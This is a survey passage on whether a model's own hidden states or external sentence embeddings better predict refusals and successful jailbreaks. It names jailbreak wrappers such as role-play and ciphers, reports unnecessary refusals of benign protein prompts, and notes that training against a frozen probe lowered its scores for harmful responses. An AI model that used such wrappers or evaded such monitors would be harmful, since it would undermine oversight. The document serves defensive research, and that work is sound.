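# Hidden states or external sentence embeddings: which better predicts how a language model responds to a harmful request

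## The question and what a fair comparison requires

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The training usually works, but a model that refuses a request in one wording may comply with it in another. People who want the harmful answer surround the request with text that makes the model more likely to comply, such as a role-play, a claim of authority, or a string of odd characters. This text is a wrapper, and a wrapped request that gets the harmful answer is a successful jailbreak.

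Researchers can train a small classifier to predict whether a language model will refuse a request before the model writes its first word. The classifier needs the prompt as numbers, and these have two obvious sources. One is the target model, meaning the model whose response is being predicted, which computes long lists of numbers called hidden states as it processes the prompt. The other is a separate network, unconnected to the target model, that turns any text into a single list of numbers called a sentence embedding.

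The comparison matters partly for practical reasons. Only someone who runs the target model can read its hidden states, but anyone can embed a prompt, even one meant for a model behind a commercial interface. The comparison also affects what we can conclude from a successful classifier. If an outside embedding predicts just as well, the signal was available in the request itself, and we learn little about the target model in particular by finding it in the hidden states. If the hidden states predict better in a fair test, the margin is an own-model advantage, meaning that they capture something in the target model's processing of the prompt that outside representations miss.

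### Hidden states and probes

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, which splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, so a prompt produces one hidden state per token per layer.

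Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Most experiments use the last token's state because only that state can depend on the entire prompt. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied when small models decline factual questions that they cannot answer. For each question to Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 28 layers, Kazei stored 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers from the last prompt token, one for the input and one for each layer. A single linear step turns the last of these vectors into the scores that determine the first word of the answer.

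A probe is a small classifier that takes one such vector and returns a probability. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the standard form,

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight, adds up the products and *b*, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a prompt lies. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels of the training prompts as well as possible. The target model itself stays unchanged.

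A probe often has thousands of weights but only hundreds of labelled prompts to train on, so it can fit its training labels perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, and some also shrink the input. Kazei, for example, compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers before fitting. A more flexible classifier does not necessarily help. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), linear probes did better than small neural networks on held-out data at predicting whether a model had read instructions planted by an attacker.

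An accurate probe shows that the hidden state and the label are correlated, but not that the target model relies on the same information when it refuses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because the researcher trains the probe after the model and for a different task, and nothing ties the probe's features to the model's computation. The limitation doesn't matter for pure prediction, but it does when someone treats a probe's accuracy as an explanation of refusal.

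### Sentence embeddings

The encoder, the network that makes a sentence embedding, is usually a transformer too, but it is trained for a different purpose. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) builds on BERT, an earlier language encoder that could compare two sentences only by processing them together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences that way took about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT gives each sentence its own vector and compares the vectors, which reduces the search to about five seconds.

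The encoder pools the vectors of a sentence's tokens into a single vector. *DefSent* (2021) lists the three options in Sentence-BERT: keep the vector of a special first token, average the vectors of all tokens, or take the largest value in each dimension. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two sentence vectors reflects how similar the sentences are. One of the training objectives that *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) describes uses triplets: an anchor sentence, a similar sentence, and a dissimilar one. The encoder's weights change until the anchor's vector is closer to that of the similar sentence than to that of the dissimilar one.

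Nothing in the embedding model's training concerns refusals. Suppose one model answers questions about picking locks and another declines them. Such a question has the same embedding in both cases, and only the label differs. A classifier built on embeddings therefore learns about the target model only from the labels, whereas a hidden state also reflects how the target model's weights process that particular prompt.

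An external embedding model can be as large as the target model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), a study of predicting whether models would answer questions correctly, compared an embedding model with 8 billion parameters to target models with 7 to 9 billion. Other experiments don't use sentence embeddings. They compare the target's hidden states with a text baseline, such as a classifier over word counts, or with the hidden states of a second language model. A word-count classifier tests whether the vocabulary of the prompt is enough to predict the response. A second model's hidden states test whether another capable model's processing of the prompt predicts the response as well as the target's does. Both comparisons are relevant here, but neither establishes whether hidden states predict the response better than sentence embeddings do.

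### Harmful intent and outcome

"Predicting refusal" can mean predicting either of two labels. Harmful intent is whether the request asks for something harmful. The outcome is whether a particular target model refuses or produces the harmful content. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) writes *H(x)* for the harmful intent of a prompt *x* and *Y<sub>m</sub>(x)* for whether model *m* emits a harmful completion. The subscript marks that the outcome depends on the model. The outcome also depends on the decoding setting (the rule for choosing each next word) and the judge (the person or program that labels the response).

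The number of harmful responses depends on both the model and the judge. Luo and colleagues gave the same 100 wrapped harmful requests to three models. According to one automated judge, Llama produced harmful content for 27, Mistral for 70 and Qwen for 10. A second judge marked 14 of the same Llama responses as harmful, all of them among the first judge's 27.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how decoding settings affect responses to 876 harmful prompts. Each of four models answered every prompt under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures (the amount of randomness in word choice) with five random seeds. A judge labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of these changes come from the judging, since two judges agreed on only 89.1% of the responses that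 both labelled. Some also come from the middle category, because counting every partial answer as a refusal cuts the average rate of change from 24.9% to 11.4%, which is still too high to ignore.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) isolates the same effect by sampling responses to a single wrapped prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. Three models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. A classifier that works from the prompt gets the same input all 100 times, whether that input is a hidden state or an embedding, so at best it can predict how often the model complies, which limits both sources equally. Because responses vary, a label taken from one random response is also a noisy target. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one response matched the majority of five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and for 90.3% at temperature one.

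Labels for harmful intent take much less work to obtain than labels for the model's response, because they come with the dataset. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes both options: inheriting the label from the source dataset, which doesn't show how the model responded, or generating a response and labeling what the model did.

### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, depends on a cut-off and on how common each label is. If a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, a classifier that always predicts refusal is 95% accurate without using any information from the prompt. Most of the experiments therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

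AUROC is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. Suppose a score is meant to be higher for harmful prompts that succeed, and it gives two successful prompts 0.8 and 0.4 and three failed prompts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score orders five of the six pairs correctly, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank failures above successes. Reversing the ranking in this example would give 0.17.

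AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance or help choose the threshold for blocking a prompt. It is also unreliable when one class is small. With five successes in a test set, each has a fifth of the weight, so one unusual prompt can change the AUROC by up to 0.2.

An invented test set of 200 prompts shows how much the choice of label matters. One hundred prompts are harmful, and the target model refuses 95 of them and complies with five. The other hundred are benign, and it answers them all. A perfect detector of harmful intent, used to predict refusal, is right about the 100 benign prompts and the 95 refusals, for an accuracy of 97.5%. Its AUROC for refusal is 0.976 over the whole set but 0.5 on the harmful prompts alone, because it gives them all the same score. It therefore cannot identify the five harmful requests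 that the model will answer, which are the ones a safety filter is meant to catch.

If hidden states and embeddings both detect harmful intent perfectly, even a flawless predictor of the outcome can beat either by at most 2.5 points on this test set. A near-tie is therefore almost certain in such a mixed set, and it gives almost no evidence about which source better predicts the model's behaviour. Real detectors can also do worse than the hypothetical one. Luo and colleagues measured a score that detected harmful intent well but ranked successful jailbreaks below failed ones.

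### Both representations are functions of the prompt

When the target model's weights are fixed, the prompt fully determines the hidden state at any layer and position, just as it determines the embedding. Any uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the prompt is known comes from random word choice and from the judge. Neither representation captures that randomness, so neither can hold more information about the outcome than the prompt does.

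Information theory has a name for this result, the data processing inequality: no computation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with something else. With *X* for the prompt, *h* for the hidden state, *e* for the embedding and *Y* for the outcome,

$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;X) \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y;e) \le I(Y;X).$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this argument against a common interpretation of probes. They showed that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, provided no two sentences share the same vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that the kind of transformer considered here, under mild assumptions about its components and training, gives two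 different prompts different last-token hidden states with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

So the last hidden state in principle loses nothing, and an embedding could at best equal it in mutual information. But the raw text scores equally high, as does an encrypted copy of it, so this measure doesn't settle which predicts better in practice. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of a code that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer. The code has the same mutual information with any label as a rich representation of the sentence, yet nobody could train a useful classifier on the integers. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could run the target model on the prompt and see what it does.

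Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that observer with a limited one. They first fix a family *V* of allowed predictors, for example all probes of the form above. The uncertainty that remains after seeing *X* is then the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that *X* brings:

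$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

Here *f[x](y)* is the probability that predictor *f*, given *x*, assigns to the true label *y*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If *V* is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the message far more useful to a reader with no key and little time. The layers of a language model can similarly turn a property spread across many words of a prompt into a single direction that a linear probe can find. An encoder also transforms the prompt, but in a way that captures similarity of meaning. The theory doesn't determine which of the two makes the outcome easier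 to extract, so the question needs experiments.

In the invented test set, an observer who knows only that the model refuses 95 of 200 prompts has 0.998 bits of uncertainty about each outcome. Knowing whether each prompt is harmful removes all uncertainty about the benign prompts and leaves 0.286 bits for each harmful one, an average of 0.143 bits across the whole set. That knowledge alone therefore removes about 86% of the uncertainty. Any advantage one source has over the other in predicting behaviour, beyond detecting harm, must come from the remaining 14%.

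A limited number of examples is a further constraint. The definition refers to the best predictor in the family, which a researcher with 500 labelled prompts may not find. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between that predictor and the one the researcher does find. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the richness of the family. Pimentel and colleagues give an example. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as plain word vectors that ignore context. In their estimates, however, BERT's vectors contained less in six of eleven languages, which they attribute to finite training data. Similarly, a hidden state can predict worse than an embedding even when it contains all the information, because there are too few examples to locate it.

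Ashuach and colleagues treat a hidden state as having a public part, which any model processing the same question could supply, and a private part, which reflects the particular model, such as whether it retrieved a fact. The private part is what the target model's own state might add to a prediction. For refusals, it might be how this model's safety training affects its response to this phrasing. "Private" here means hard to work out from the prompt without the target model's weights, not absent from the prompt. To look for the private part, they compared sources on questions where models disagree.

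A distribution shift is a difference between the prompts a classifier was trained on and those it is used on, such as a different dataset, a different language or a new wrapper. A classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, if every harmful prompt comes from one collection and every benign prompt from another, the classifier can separate them by punctuation or length. Hidden states and embeddings both carry such features. The source that predicts better on familiar prompts may therefore predict worse on unfamiliar ones, so measuring usable information on only one set of prompts is not enough to detect this change.

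### Controls

For a difference in scores to say something about the two sources, the experiment has to rule out other explanations. A fair comparison needs at least these six controls:

1. Both classifiers get the same prompts, the same outcome labels and the same folds. (In cross-validation a researcher splits the data into parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on that one and rotates.) They should also get the same tuning effort. Luo and colleagues, for instance, searched the same range of penalties for their word-count baseline as for their internal classifier. Encoder size belongs here as well, since a large target model may beat a tiny encoder merely by being the better reader.

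2. Related prompts stay in one fold. If the plain version of a request is in the training data and its wrapped version is in the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising the request. Luo and colleagues kept every version of a base request together. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies the same rule to attempts at the same task.

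3. The choice of layer and token position must not use the test data. The best of 29 layers will look good partly by luck, while an embedding usually gets a single try. Kazei warns that a margin of a couple of points over the text baselines may reflect nothing else. The remedy is to choose inside the training folds, a procedure called nested cross-validation, or to average over layers, as Ashuach and colleagues do. A researcher who tries several encoders and reports the best has the same problem in reverse.

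4. A text baseline runs alongside. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes with naive Bayes, a decades-old method that here needs only counts of short word sequences. If the counts do as well as the probe, the probe may have picked up the same surface patterns. A run with shuffled labels is a cheap extra check on the procedure itself and should land near 0.5; Luo and colleagues got 0.497.

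5. The results include a score for harmful prompts alone. Otherwise the easy separation of harmful from benign can hide everything else, as it does in the 200-prompt example.

6. At least one test involves a distribution shift, with a whole dataset or a whole family of wrappers held out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to separate malicious from benign prompts and saw AUROC drop from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when each test dataset was new. Deliberately misleading wording is another such test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used it with a different label, the kind of capability a query calls for: probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right for 79% of the queries, against about 62% for sentence embeddings and for two baselines built on words.

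Even then, subtracting one score from the other can mislead. Suppose the embedding captures which topics a model tends to refuse, and the hidden state captures whether a wrapper is working. Their scores could be equal although each contains something that the other lacks. Hewitt and colleagues get around this by training one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state joined end to end, then taking the difference:

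$$\mathrm{Perf}([e;h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([e;0]).$$

*Perf* is the score on test data, and the zeros stand in for the hidden state. This test measures only what the hidden state adds to the embedding, so information missing from the hidden state doesn't count against it. Adding the embedding to the hidden state instead shows whether the embedding contributes anything the hidden state doesn't.

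## Classifiers built on external sentence embeddings

Most published classifiers that use only the prompt learn to recognise jailbreak prompts. Few learn to predict whether a particular model will refuse, and those tend to use word counts or a fine-tuned encoder rather than ready-made sentence embeddings.

### Recognising jailbreak prompts

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) tests four embedding models with four kinds of classifier. The classifiers predict whether a prompt is a jailbreak, and the experiment involves no target model. The embedding models range from two encoders by Meta and the data company Snowflake, which each produce 768 numbers per prompt, to NV-Embed, which builds on a 7-billion-parameter language model and produces 4,096. The classifiers are a vector database, which labels a prompt by its closest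 matches among stored examples, a small neural network, and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). The data came from three collections and, after duplicates were removed, contained 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts. Four fifths of the data was used for training.

Because jailbreaks are rare in this data, the results use the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks) and recall (the share of jailbreaks that get flagged). The best pair on the held-out data was Snowflake's embeddings with a random forest. The table compares it with PromptGuard, a classifier that Meta trained to detect jailbreaks.

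| Test set | F1, Snowflake and random forest | Jailbreaks missed | Other prompts flagged | F1, PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the same data | 0.83 | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.45 |
| JailbreakHub | 0.96 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.30 |
| ToxicChat | 0.28 | 81.3% | 0.2% | 0.53 |

Later work cites the JailbreakHub score, which probably overstates performance on unseen prompts. Galinkin and Sablotny credit both JailbreakHub and the largest part of their training data to the same researchers, who collected jailbreaks from sites such as Reddit and Discord, so the two datasets may share prompts. An overlap would also explain why the classifier did better on JailbreakHub than on the held-out part of its own data. The classifier missed four in five jailbreaks on ToxicChat, a harder test made up of user prompts from a different source.

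The choice of embedding model made almost no difference on the held-out data, where the best classifier for each of the four models scored between 0.824 and 0.833. Even copying the label of the closest stored prompt gave 0.79. On JailbreakHub, however, a random forest using Nvidia's NVE5, one of the four, scored only 0.62. Embedding models that perform similarly on familiar prompts can therefore perform very differently on others, so a comparison that uses only one to represent external embeddings may depend on which one it uses.

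Simple text features also compete well with embeddings on this kind of data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) also used "jailbreak prompt" as the label and drew most of its prompts from the same researchers' collection. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.912 on vectors from an unmodified BERT and 0.954 on weighted word counts, while a decision-tree method reached 0.987 on those counts. A proper sentence encoder might have done better than BERT, whose standard training doesn't aim to place similar texts close together. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a similar result by Corll, whose linear classifier on short character sequences had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.59 for a newer version of PromptGuard.

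Training the encoder itself on the task helps much more than changing the classifier on top. When Hawkins and colleagues did this with BERT, the AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.997. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) adjusts the encoder to move the embeddings of harmful and benign prompts apart. With the adjusted encoder, classifying prompts by their distances to a few reference points was only 0.30 percentage points less accurate than using a trained classifier on each of two benchmarks. These adapted encoders contain no information about how a target model responds, because their training labels record only which prompts people consider harmful or jailbreaks.

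### Blocking a new attack after a few examples

Embedding classifiers take little compute to refit, so they could suit a fast response to new attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who notices a few successful jailbreaks and wants to block others of the same kind. The study used six attack strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher or hiding it inside a coding task. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations, each modelled on an observed example but asking for something else.

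One of the five defences tested embeds every prompt with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a sentence encoder with about 23 million parameters, and classifies the embedding with logistic regression. The training set has 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts, nearly all of them generated variations, and 6,000 ordinary user queries. Each ordinary query counts five times as much as an attack, so training penalises false alarms more heavily.

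The training labels identify jailbreak prompts, but the evaluation measures whether attacks succeed. The observed examples had succeeded against the target, while the generated variations were labeled as jailbreaks whether or not they would work. Some variations no longer contained the harmful request. One that was meant to ask for a bomb asked for a community warning device instead. In the evaluation, a judge model assessed whether each new attack drew a harmful response from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and the attack success rate is the share that did.

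With one observed example per attack strategy, adding the variations roughly halved the attack success rate against the embedding classifier, averaged over familiar attacks and altered versions of them. It cut the rate against the best defence, a fine-tuned guard model, from 12% to about 1.3%. The embedding classifier also lost more of its effectiveness than the guard model when attackers altered a strategy, for example by switching from a Caesar cipher to Morse code. All five defences made the system refuse more harmless queries.

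A low attack success rate doesn't show that the embeddings predict outcomes. An outcome predictor has to tell successful attacks from failed ones, but a classifier can bring the rate to zero by blocking every wrapped prompt, including those the target would have refused anyway.

### Predicting refusals from the prompt

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, predicted a target's actual responses without access to its internals. They sent ChatGPT questions from a Quora dataset that marks each one as sincere or insincere, with insincere meaning that the question is meant to shock or to make a statement. They labelled 1,706 responses by hand, 985 to Quora questions and nearly all the rest to prompts about political figures. They trained a classifier on this data to recognise refusals, and it was right 96.5% of the time. They then used it to label the responses to another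 10,000 Quora questions, which gave them training data for predicting refusal from the question alone.

On the 985 hand-labelled Quora questions, a fine-tuned BERT predicted the outcome correctly 75.9% of the time, logistic regression on word and phrase counts 73.9%, and a random forest 72.2%. Always predicting compliance would be right about 69% of the time, because ChatGPT complied with 93% of the roughly 400 sincere questions and 53% of the roughly 600 insincere ones. A perfect detector of insincerity could not beat that figure on its own, because compliance was the more likely outcome in both groups. The text therefore carried some information about ChatGPT's behaviour beyond the dataset's label, but it raised accuracy by only about seven points.

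Reuter and Schulze suspected that better classifiers could predict refusal more accurately, since they doubted that randomness in ChatGPT's answers was what limited theirs. The words that best predicted refusal included "trump", "stupid" and plural names of groups such as "muslims", while "what are" predicted compliance. They defined refusal broadly, including responses that redirect the user, dispute the premise or disown the answer they go on to give. Many of the questions are also offensive rather than dangerous. Kazei's more recent comparison also uses a real outcome as its label, though its refusals concern missing knowledge. In that comparison, a probe beat word counts by 7.4 points.

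Later work treats predicting another model's behaviour as a general task. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses the term "assessor" for a model that predicts, prompt by prompt, whether another model's output will be acceptable, which can include being safe. An assessor can also learn about a target model from its past responses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) embeds text written by 79 models with an external encoder and uses the embeddings to predict how easily attackers can jailbreak each model. These embeddings contain information about the target, but the method makes one prediction per model, so it doesn't identify which prompts will jailbreak it.

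### When an update changes the outcomes

Developers replace their models often, and an update affects the two sources differently. An external encoder doesn't change, so every prompt keeps its old vector and the classifier makes exactly the same predictions as before. Only the correct answers change. Let *A* be the classifier's accuracy on the old model, *d* the share of prompts whose outcome changed, and *q* the share of those prompts that the classifier used to get right. Each changed outcome turns a correct prediction into an error or an error into a correct prediction, so the accuracy on the new model is

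$$A' = A - d\,(2q - 1).$$

Suppose the classifier was 90% accurate and a tenth of the outcomes changed. If it had been right about 90% of the changed prompts, its accuracy falls to 82%. If those prompts were mostly borderline cases and it had been right about only 60% of them, its accuracy falls to 88%. The loss can never exceed *d*, the share of outcomes that changed. The classifier's scores are the same as before, so only fresh responses from the new model can show that the labels are out of date.

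Some model updates change outcomes much more than others. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, five times each, and sorted the prompts by the biological risk of the protein. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused 32.9% and 33.3% of attempts on the benign prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. A classifier that correctly predicted every Opus 4.6 response to these benign prompts would be wrong about at least 43% of Opus 4.7's responses. All three versions refused every attempt on the riskiest prompts, so labels from the earlier versions stayed valid there.

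Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the whole system through which users access them, which may include filters, and not specifically to the model weights. If a separate filter blocks a prompt, the target model's hidden states might not reflect that decision, so they may predict it no better than external embeddings do.

Updates can also make a model more permissive. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found substantially fewer default refusals from newer GPT and Claude models than from their predecessors. Users may not know an update has happened. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the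 two tests.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also provides some evidence of stability, finding that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the rate of unnecessary refusals on one benchmark rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. But similar overall rates can hide changes on individual prompts. If a new model refuses ten prompts that the old one answered and answers ten that the old one refused, the overall rate stays the same, so it doesn't show whether an outcome classifier's predictions still hold for individual prompts.

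### When an update moves the hidden states

For a probe, the inputs change as well as the outcomes, because the new model computes different hidden states for the same prompt. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that even tiny "embedding drift" can destroy a safety classifier. Their embeddings are last-token hidden states from two Qwen language models, not vectors from a separate sentence encoder. The labels record whether people rated an online comment as toxic, so the experiment involves no requests or refusals.

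They trained logistic regression on the original vectors, scaled to length one, and then altered the test vectors to imitate an update. In the main version, they added random noise to every coordinate and rescaled the result. AUROC started between 0.85 and 0.90 and fell to 0.50 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.028. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence stays high because the noise can flip the sign of a prompt's score without reducing its magnitude, and the sigmoid turns any score of large magnitude into a probability near 0 or 1.

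The experiment is weaker evidence about real updates than its headline suggests. Sahoo and colleagues add noise of 0.02 independently to each of 896 coordinates, so the total noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. That turns a vector of length one by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree they describe. They also report a similar collapse when they shift all the vectors in one fixed direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift changes every prompt's score by nearly the same amount and should leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, almost unchanged.

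Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested real successors instead. The study used four base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. Each has an instruction-tuned successor, the developer's chat version, and a distilled successor, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on text from its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models' hidden states to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest. The safe prompts in this 450-prompt set deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to that model's two successors.

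The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and moving to a successor changed these scores by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Yet the hidden states had changed a lot, with the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turning by 17 to 35 degrees.

Simple geometry explains part of this robustness. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres *s* widths apart, then

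$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an idealised case, turning the safety direction by an angle θ multiplies the separation *s* by cos θ. A 30-degree turn keeps 87% of it, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes did better than that on the distilled models, where they kept 88 to 98% of the separation available to a newly trained probe. Any movement at right angles to a probe's direction leaves its scores unchanged.

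The vectors moved by similar amounts in the two studies, but the results were opposite. Judging by the cosines Tsatsos reports, distillation rotated the vectors of individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, about as much as the noise that ruined the classifiers of Sahoo and colleagues. The results probably differ because the noise moves each prompt in its own random direction, whereas training moves related prompts together and preserves much of their arrangement. Reinforcement learning alone rotated the vectors by only about one degree.

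The two studies also disagree about instruction tuning. Sahoo and colleagues found toxic and safe comments harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model, but they compared a small base model with a much larger tuned one. Tsatsos compared models built from the same base and found that newly trained probes did slightly better on the successor in all eight cases. Tsatsos's comparison is better controlled, but it uses a different task.

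A deployed probe may need a new threshold after a model update even if its AUROC is stable. At the default cut-off, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of them on the distilled models. If an update raises the scores of harmful and benign prompts alike, their ranking stays the same but false alarms increase. Deliberate training can instead lower the scores. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning a model against a frozen probe lowered the scores of all its responses until the average harmful one fell on the benign side of the boundary.

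Tsatsos used labels for what a well-calibrated model should refuse, and these don't change when a model is updated. The result therefore supports reusing a probe for harmful intent, at least in these model families, but doesn't show whether a probe for outcomes would still work after an update. An outcome probe could have an advantage over a classifier built on external embeddings. If an update teaches the target to refuse a wrapper that used to work, the hidden states may shift in a way that leads the old probe to predict a refusal. A frozen embedding classifier would make the same prediction as before, because the prompt's embedding doesn't depend on the target.

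When the target model changes, an embedding classifier that detects harmful intent can stay the same, while a probe for it needs at least a new threshold. If the two predict outcomes instead, both need new labels, which requires running the updated model on the training prompts again. Anyone who runs the model can save its hidden states during the same run, so refitting a probe takes little more work than refitting an embedding classifier.

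## Predicting refusals and jailbreak success from the model's own hidden states

Probes trained on labels of the target model's actual behaviour predict refusals and successful jailbreaks well when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Much of that accuracy could come from recognising the kind of prompt, so it is less clear how much depends on the target model.

### Probes that abstain when unsure

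Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict features of a whole response from the prompt alone. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, and in many experiments they required it to write out its reasoning before answering. The probes' input was the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 18 of 32. The labels came from the model's own output, such as whether it answered or declined, so nobody had to label responses by hand.

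The probe makes a prediction only when it is confident. To set the threshold, Ashok and May run the trained probe on a separate validation set. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the probe gives to its preferred label for validation prompt *i*. They choose the lowest threshold *q* for which

$$\frac{\text{number of prompts with } p_i \ge q \text{ and a correct prediction}}{\text{number of prompts with } p_i \ge q} \ge \alpha,$$

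with α set to 0.9. When the probe's confidence reaches the threshold, the system returns its prediction and the model doesn't need to write a response. Otherwise the model responds as usual. Suppose that, out of 100 validation prompts, 60 have a confidence of at least 0.7 and the probe is right about 51 of them, or 85%. Another 20 drop out at a threshold of 0.8, and the probe is right about 37 of the remaining 40, or 92.5%. If these were the only two options, the system would use 0.8 and make predictions for about 40% of new prompts.

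The procedure draws on conformal prediction, a family of methods with provable limits on the error rate. The limits hold only if the validation and new prompts are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A new kind of jailbreak violates that condition. The probes sometimes missed the 90% target even on familiar data. When they predicted whether the model would follow a required data format, their confident predictions were as little as 84% accurate.

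Ashok and May tested refusal on three datasets. SelfAware and KnownUnknown mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its reasoning and then either answer or decline. WildJailbreak contains benign requests and malicious ones, some stated plainly and some wrapped in a jailbreak. The probes gave confident predictions for a little over 15% of KnownUnknown, 44% of SelfAware and 83% of WildJailbreak, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct.

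The WildJailbreak result is the most relevant here, but its outcome label is close to a label for harmful intent. The model was prompted to refuse malicious requests and comply with the rest, so if it followed this instruction, its refusals would match the dataset's malicious labels. A perfect detector of malicious requests could therefore predict most outcomes correctly without identifying any successful jailbreaks, as in the invented 200-prompt test set. The published figures combine malicious and benign prompts, so they don't rule this out.

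A revised version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. This figure, like the attack success rates in the rapid-response experiments, doesn't show that the probes can distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Ashok and May did not test a text baseline or an external encoder. Their results therefore show that hidden states can predict outcomes, but not that they do so better than the words of the prompt. Chan and colleagues (2025) did include text baselines, but they made their predictions after the model had written out its reasoning. A linear probe on the hidden states from that reasoning predicted whether the final response would be safe, with an F1 score averaging 13 points higher than the text-based methods.

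### Unfamiliar datasets and failed predictions

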